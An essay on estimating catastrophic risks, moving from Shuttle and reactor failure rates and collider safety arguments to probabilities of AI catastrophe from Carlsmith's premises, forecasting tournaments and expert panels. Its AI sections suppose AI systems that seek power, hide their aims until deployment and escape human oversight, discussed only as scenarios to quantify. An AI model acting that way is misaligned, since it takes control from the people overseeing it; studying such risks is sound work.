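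They proposed that designers of new systems add a margin for risks that nobody knows about or takes seriously enough. They used the failure histories of other rockets to estimate that the initial risk had been about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which was built in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two risks were almost equal for Delta, which reused proven parts from an earlier rocket. Designers can use these factors as a rough guide, but the factors vary widely, from one to ten, and choosing one requires judging how much the new system resembles each of the old ones.

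### A test within years

Two losses in 135 flights give an average risk of about 1 in 68 per flight, with a 90% interval from 1 in 380 to 1 in 22. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 1 in 11,000, and at 1 in 1,000 it would still have been under 1%. Every serious assessment after Challenger lies inside the interval, so the two losses don't show which was most accurate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a risk of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 100, NASA would have needed about 900 flights, which would have taken 200 years at the Shuttle's average pace.

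Reactor estimates are harder to check against experience because they are much lower. At 1 in 100 per flight and four or five flights a year, NASA could expect to lose a Shuttle about every 22 years. The *Reactor Safety Study* implied a core melt about every 200 years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The Challenger accident discredited the Shuttle's most extreme estimate less than five years after the first launch.

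Frequent flights also produced warnings well before a shuttle was lost. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea, so its engineers could inspect the seals for damage from the gas. They first found damage after the second flight, in November 1981, more than four years before the Challenger accident.

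## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: allowing for a wrong argument

Physicists had no earlier trials, component failure rates or warning signs like the Shuttle's damaged seals to draw on when they assessed whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere or a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Their case for safety was an argument from physics, so the risk depended mainly on whether that argument was right.

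### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and if that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe said that Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while he himself did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

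Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared two rates. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass energy to the electrons around them, and the hot electrons emit radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. The report's safety factor is the ratio

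energy lost / energy gained

and the reaction dies out if this stays above 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that every collision between two nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor fell to about 2 at around 100 billion degrees. They thought no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Doing so would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material even if all the energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% of it to go there. In a larger volume of hot air, escaping radiation would also take more energy from the electrons, cooling the reaction further.

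The report gives no figure for the probability of ignition. It mentions a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

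### The "three in a million" figure

The probability usually attached to this episode comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959. Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that, according to the interview, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

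Bethe offered two explanations for the number. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition at all. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he seems never to have corrected Buck's account. That is reasonable evidence about what Compton said, but not that anyone had calculated the figure. The analysis in LA-602 produces a ratio of energies, and nothing in it turns a safety factor of 2 into three chances in a million. (The story has since inspired a proposal that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant".)

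Teller described the remaining doubt better in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test in July than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. This is model uncertainty, or doubt about whether the argument behind a conclusion is right.

### Cosmic rays and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a physicist trying to calm fears about black holes seems to have started a new controversy by discussing strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, convert them into strange matter, and grow until it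 consumed the Earth.

The physicist Frank Wilczek had called this "not plausible" before he joined the four-man committee that Brookhaven's director appointed to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) argued that a disaster needed four unlikely things to be true: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it had to survive, collisions had to produce them, and their charge had to be negative.

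The committee also argued from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have always caused similar collisions. One fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above had already occurred where their effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years. If each was no more dangerous than a natural one, the risk could hardly exceed

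2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

A similar argument against dangerous strangelets relied on the Moon's survival. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and cosmic-ray iron has struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times. If RHIC were to produce one dangerous strangelet, collisions on the Moon should already have produced about 10¹⁷. But a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so a strangelet made on the Moon would move fast and might break up before it slowed down. RHIC's beams met head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Allowing for this difference made the bounds on the risk far weaker.

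A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore considered strangelets formed in space, where some would move slowly enough to survive. Stars would eventually absorb them and explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. Kent compared the resulting bounds on the risk of destroying the Earth in ten years of operation:

| Evidence and assumption | First version | Revised version |
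|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron on iron at lower energies | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Moon, heavier nuclei on iron at lower energies | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Moon, iron on iron at RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Exploding stars, rapid destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | unchanged |

These are upper bounds that depend on assumptions, and the true risk could be zero. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that the Moon gives no useful bound if only collisions between very heavy nuclei count. Strangelets that decayed after a few years could destroy the Earth but would disappear long before reaching a star.

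### Mistakes in the safety case

The first version of the Brookhaven review described even the 1 in 10,000 bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how the committee had gone wrong. If RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have received at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be about e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon is only one, and its chance of surviving is

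e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

The Moon's survival therefore excludes near-certain disaster but is little evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

The CERN group claimed that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade, or 1 in 500 million per year, gives a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period. Kent also multiplied the bound by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths, more than he thought anyone would accept from an experiment. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd". It would be misleading as an estimate of RHIC's danger, but Kent was asking whether the bound alone was reassuring enough, which requires assuming that the risk is as high as the bound allows.

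After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said it was relying on the theoretical arguments. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not seek authorisation again on that basis. His own published paper mistakenly doubled the committee's weakest bound, an error he corrected in 2015.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a deeper problem that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after RHIC had run for five years. People can only observe a world that has survived, so everyone alive would see an unbroken record of safety even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to correct for this. If disasters were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed rather late. They put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so correcting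 the flaw did not change the practical conclusion, though the new figure depends on a model of how planets form.

### Three arguments about black holes

Wilczek had also argued that existing accelerators could not make black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. By the time CERN was preparing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), physicists were discussing whether it might produce black holes. Most expected any that formed to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed such evaporation.

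Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which mattered only if the previous ones failed. They first argued that several physical theories predict that microscopic black holes would evaporate quickly. If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already destroyed it. Only stable black holes that lost their charge could pass through the Earth if made by cosmic rays but stay in it if made by the LHC. Giddings and Mangano calculated that these black holes would either grow too slowly to destroy the Earth in its lifetime or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

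They concluded that there was no significant risk but published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues objected that such a number answers the wrong question. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the public needs P(X):

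P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the flaw term. Lowering the reported risk to 1 in 10⁴⁰ would leave the answer at 1 in a million.

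An argument can be flawed in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he greatly underestimated the Earth's age, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a calculation confused metric and imperial units. The example most relevant to atmospheric ignition is the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They made this mistake even though they understood the basic physics and knew that an error could kill people.

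To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues began with retracted papers in a biomedical database. About 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted, but one statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. To estimate how often people make arithmetic errors, they used hospital records, in which 1–2% of drug administrations involved a dosing error. They also noted that the CERN group's argument had around 30 steps. An error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

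These rates show that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonably high guess, but none of them measures how often safety arguments wrongly rule out a disaster. A retracted biology paper is a poor comparison for a physics review with several independent checks. Many errors are also harmless, as Tegmark and Bostrom's correction showed. Counting harmless errors as flaws raises P(not A), but it should lower P(X | not A) correspondingly, since most arguments with such errors still reach the right conclusion. A high error rate therefore does not by itself establish a high risk.

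### The probability with no obvious source

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. With a reported risk of 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it determines the result almost completely:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
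| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The Lewis Committee averaged over models of the control rods, and the common-cause model started from a known failure rate for single rods. No such record exists for strangelets. The best substitute is to ask what would still make the disaster unlikely if the safety argument were wrong. If the Moon argument failed, for example, strange matter would still have to meet the four theoretical conditions. But someone would then have to estimate the probability that it meets them, and the Moon argument was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

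Ord and colleagues asked how small P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with 6.5 billion people at risk, the flaw term must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, P(X | not A) must then be below 0.15%. They concluded that anyone relying on the safety report needed to give an argument for a value that low. This is a fair demand, but it does not show that the true value is higher, and a physicist who considers all the disaster mechanisms far-fetched may put it well below 0.15%.

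They also considered several objections to their own argument. One is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can hardly fall any further. Another is that their own reasoning might be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case the reported 1 in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million.

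Another worry is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Its defenders replied that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster, and the risks cancel. This reply doesn't extend to colliders, because physicists had described a possible mechanism for a disaster. Kent noted that one could weigh the risk against the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives, although that would justify taking the risk rather than show that it is negligible.

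Adding independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, is the most practical remedy. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both fail only once in a million cases. But arguments can share flaws. If a tenth of each argument's flaws are common to both, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, so the second argument reduces the chance of failure by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. Kent warned of this in the case of RHIC, because the bounds from cosmic rays relied on some of the same theory as the arguments they were meant to back up. Both Kent and Ord et al. recommended having a separate team look for flaws in the safety case.

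The correction matters most for very small estimates. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error might move a 10% estimate only to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point about AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The arguments behind those probabilities may still be unreliable. If a 10% estimate has an even chance of resting on a bad argument, the total could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely disaster is if the argument is wrong.

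## Probabilities of AI catastrophe from chained steps and surveys

Analysts have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in two main ways. Some divide the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, as a reactor analyst does along one path through an event tree. Others survey a panel and report the median answer. Both methods depend almost entirely on judgment, because no AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale.

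### Carlsmith's six premises

The clearest stepwise estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Carlsmith estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems it no longer controls. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems would also make plans to reach objectives and understand how gaining power over people would help. He divided the scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

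| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that would not | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
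| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported an overall probability of about 5%. The third and fifth premises lower it most, at 40% each. He gave the third that figure because training and testing might remove much of the tendency to seek power, and because a system would need a fairly specific set of incentives to hide its aims until deployment. He gave the fifth that figure because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people would have a chance to respond before losing everything.

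In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premise he changed his mind about.

Carlsmith's arithmetic resembles a reactor study's, but his inputs are judgments rather than failure data. The *Fault Tree Handbook* told analysts to keep dividing a failure until they reached components with failure data. Carlsmith's first premise draws on forecasts of AI progress, and the others on his assessment of arguments. Dividing the problem still lets someone who disagrees with him say which step they dispute, but it does not make the total more reliable than the judgments that went into it.

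### How small changes move the total

If all of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the total would be

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 12%

If the probabilities were all ten points lower, the total would be 1.8%. Few people could justify choosing 65% over 75% for any of these premises, yet differences of that size, all in one direction, change the total by a factor of nearly seven. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly "depending on my mood".

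If everyone were certain that people will build such systems by 2070, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen after that.

Carlsmith also regrouped the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The result's match with the original version is only weak confirmation, because he deliberately made the two consistent.

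Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, treated the steps' probabilities as uncertain over several orders of magnitude and reached a best estimate of 1.6%. The essay argues that "means are misleading" here, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That can be true and still understate the danger. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the risk is 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. The median is 1%, but the probability the analyst should give to catastrophe is

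0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

As with the reactor studies' lognormal distributions, the expected number of disasters depends on the mean.

### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, but they are hard to judge because the analyst must estimate each one assuming that all the earlier premises have come true. An analyst who judges each step separately makes the same mistake as one who multiplies the failure probabilities of two generators, 0.03 by 0.03, when they share a fuel supply.

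A hypothetical version of Carlsmith's chain shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are inherently hard to control. If they are, the third, fourth and fifth premises have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%. If they are not, the probabilities are 10%, 40% and 10%. Averaged over the two cases, the premises have probabilities of 40%, 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's, and multiplying all six gives 5.1%. But the three premises tend to be true together. The correct calculation averages the products:

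(0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1) / 2 ≈ 22%

Multiplying that by the other three premises gives 11%, more than double. If the third premise came true, an analyst who updated properly would conclude that control is probably hard, and would raise the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 84% and of the fifth from 40% to 66%.

Carlsmith warned that it may be hard to imagine fully updating on earlier premises, and he explained that his 65% for the fourth premise was high because it assumed the earlier ones had come true. The example therefore shows how large such an error could be, but it isn't evidence that he made one.

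Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise concern about AI, treats this as part of a wider mistake that he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 2% chance, but Trump won the nomination. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%, so a forecaster can reach such a low figure without finding any stage especially unlikely.

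By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this corresponds to about 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then winning at the convention. Either number would have sounded overconfident on its own. If people avoid high probabilities and favor ones nearer the middle, anyone can push the overall probability toward zero by adding stages. At 80% per stage, it is 26% after six stages and 7% after twelve.

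One upset doesn't prove the method wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's stepwise estimate for cryonics "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman accepted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the technique. Carlsmith added that using fewer steps is also risky, because a forecaster who judges the conclusion directly may not notice how many things have to go wrong.

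### Routes left out and steps judged generously

A chain also understates the risk if catastrophe can happen without one of its links, which is called the completeness problem. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a less capable system might seek power. He thought these cases might add a percentage point or two. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, including people using AI to seize power.

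Unlisted accidents can only add to a total, and steps that fail together usually raise it. Carlsmith's estimate could still be too high, because the probabilities he gave the listed steps may be too high. He described his scenario as "a very specific way things could go" and suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that he had mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. If their influence had made each of his first five probabilities 15 percentage points too high, the corrected total would be about 1%.

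*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that adding routes to a catastrophe can exaggerate its probability as easily as adding stages can understate it. If a writer lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. If each really has a 0.5% chance, the total is 4.9%. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 5% and 0.5% for an event they have never seen.

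These objections show how a chained estimate can go wrong, but not whether a given estimate is too high or too low. The Lewis Committee couldn't tell which was true of the *Reactor Safety Study* either. Reactor analysts could later compare their steps with thousands of reported failures, but there is no comparable record for Carlsmith's steps.

### A tournament on human extinction

Surveys replace one person's judgment with that of many. The most elaborate on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran for four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in four stages of forecasting and debate, and rewarded arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

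The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Participants were paid to argue for months, but few changed their minds, which suggests that they disagreed not only because some lacked facts that others had. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

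The tournament also asked shorter-term questions, partly to find out whether accurate forecasters held particular views about extinction. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
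|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' probabilities than under the superforecasters'. But faster improvement in language models probably caused all four results, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

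But the two groups were almost equally accurate over the full set of questions, which included climate, energy and weapons, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual participants did no better than a rule that extended current trends, and their accuracy had practically no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

The superforecasters who gave the 0.38% estimate expected much slower AI progress than has occurred, which is a reason to trust their estimate less. The results do not equally support the experts' 3%, because someone can correctly predict how quickly AI will pass a mathematics test and still be wrong about whether a very capable system would kill anyone.

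### The panels of 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys cover less extreme disasters and specify the circumstances. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, given slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

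| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These conditions separate two questions that a single percentage runs together, how fast AI will advance and how dangerous that would be. A reader who thinks rapid progress has a one in four chance, and treats everything else as slow, gets roughly

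0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

by 2100, and can redo the sum as evidence about progress arrives.

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, whereas in 2022 the superforecasters had given extinction a far lower probability than the experts had. The two groups seem to agree that AI will probably cause serious accidents but disagree about whether one could grow into something far worse, which is the question in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

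Wording and definitions strongly affect such surveys. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an early report on the panel because of how it had presented the answers to one question, which asked forecasters to predict other people's views. A second large panel shows the effect of definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, which ranged from discrimination to cyberattacks, had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards.

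That is far above the 0.08% to 1% in the table, but it refers to a different kind of outcome. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A severe wave of fraud could meet that standard without killing anyone.

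Definitions may not explain the whole gap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance of their smaller event by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. This implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an event with the same $100 billion threshold and a much lower death toll. The two panels can agree only if intangible harm makes up most of the total, or if most of the 18 risks would lead to the same catastrophes, in which case adding the 18 figures together would count many disasters several times.

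### Public estimates and the "Compton constant"

Newspapers covered the subject in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Commentators that month also quoted figures of 10–20% from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

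The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported Hubinger's 10% figure correctly in its text, but its summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". If the risk were spread evenly over time, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

Hubinger's figure is also much higher than the panel's. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave a worse outcome more than twice that chance in less than half the time. He knows more than most of the panel about the newest systems, but he chose to work on preventing this outcome partly because it concerned him. The optimists whom the Los Angeles Times described gave no percentages. They argued that people usually fix such problems as they emerge, as with the Y2K bug, and that even a very powerful AI would need humans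 to build things for it.

The physicist Max Tegmark had already asked AI companies to do more than state a belief, telling them that it is not enough to say "we feel good about it", according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. They suggested estimating it from how often a weaker system succeeds in overseeing a stronger one, which they had measured only in simplified settings. Tegmark's own result was 90%, according to a Guardian report from May 2025, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*.

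The name is an awkward choice. Arthur Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the bomb test after calculating the odds of igniting the atmosphere, but Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up, and the physicists' 1946 report gives no probability. The paper calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number in the original interview. The proposal has some merit. If a company publishes its calculation, others can criticize the steps, which they can't do when it gives only a percentage. A standard method would also make companies' figures comparable, but if the method had a flaw, all their figures would share it. The constant also covers only one attempt at control. If each new system had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that none had escaped would fall below half after 69 systems.

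### The case against using the numbers

The best-known argument against such estimates comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They objected to governments using extinction forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. A government that restricts people's freedom, they argued, owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and nobody can explain where these numbers come from. They did not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

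One way a forecaster might convince a sceptic is to point to a reference class, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. The Industrial Revolution and animal extinctions are too different to supply a rate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably predict almost no risk, but it would describe present systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

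A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics relates an impact's size to its frequency and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor found no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave. The nearest attempts estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need, but they don't address whether anyone could control it.

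That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers". They noted that the tournament's upper-quartile estimate from AI experts was at least 100 times its lower-quartile estimate from superforecasters. Participants' written reasons contained speculation that anyone might offer, and no quantitative models of what a powerful AI would do. They also thought the estimates were more likely to be too high than too low, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting.

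They reissued the essay in October 2026 and wrote that the newer figures were no more rigorous than those of 2024. This seems right for the headline percentages. The 2026 panel asked better questions than the tournament, but its answers are still not based on a validated model.

### Whether anyone can score the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster's excellent record is not enough reason to trust an unexplained estimate of extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction and a good record can hide bad estimates of rare events. They imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes around a hundred million questions to show which is better under the logarithmic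 scoring rule and around a trillion under the Brier score, both common measures of accuracy. They concluded that nobody can detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare events.

That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on how they set up the test. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. The number of questions needed under the logarithmic rule then falls to about 100,000. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A cruder check needs even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, they have probably been overestimating, by the same rule that applies to reactors without accidents.

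An organisation could run such a test with rare events that resolve within a year, such as bank failures or large industrial accidents. The test would show whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 0.1% in those fields, but it would not answer the objection that forecasting skill may not carry over to AI. In the tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with views on risk, so it does not help in choosing whom to trust.

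### What the replies establish

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that they can help policymakers even with unique events, that they make forecasters accountable, and that they can supplement scenario planning and other qualitative methods.

A more basic reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above

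$100 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 2%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it never names a figure.

The argument is sound, but it establishes only that there is a threshold and gives no way to find out which side of it the true probability is on. A panel whose middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, like the tournament's AI experts, could not settle that for this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed choosing policies that are useful across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. This works for measures that impose little burden, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a burdensome one. Their own position on burdensome measures also depends on a judgment about probability, since they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected below the essay that if the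 forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either.

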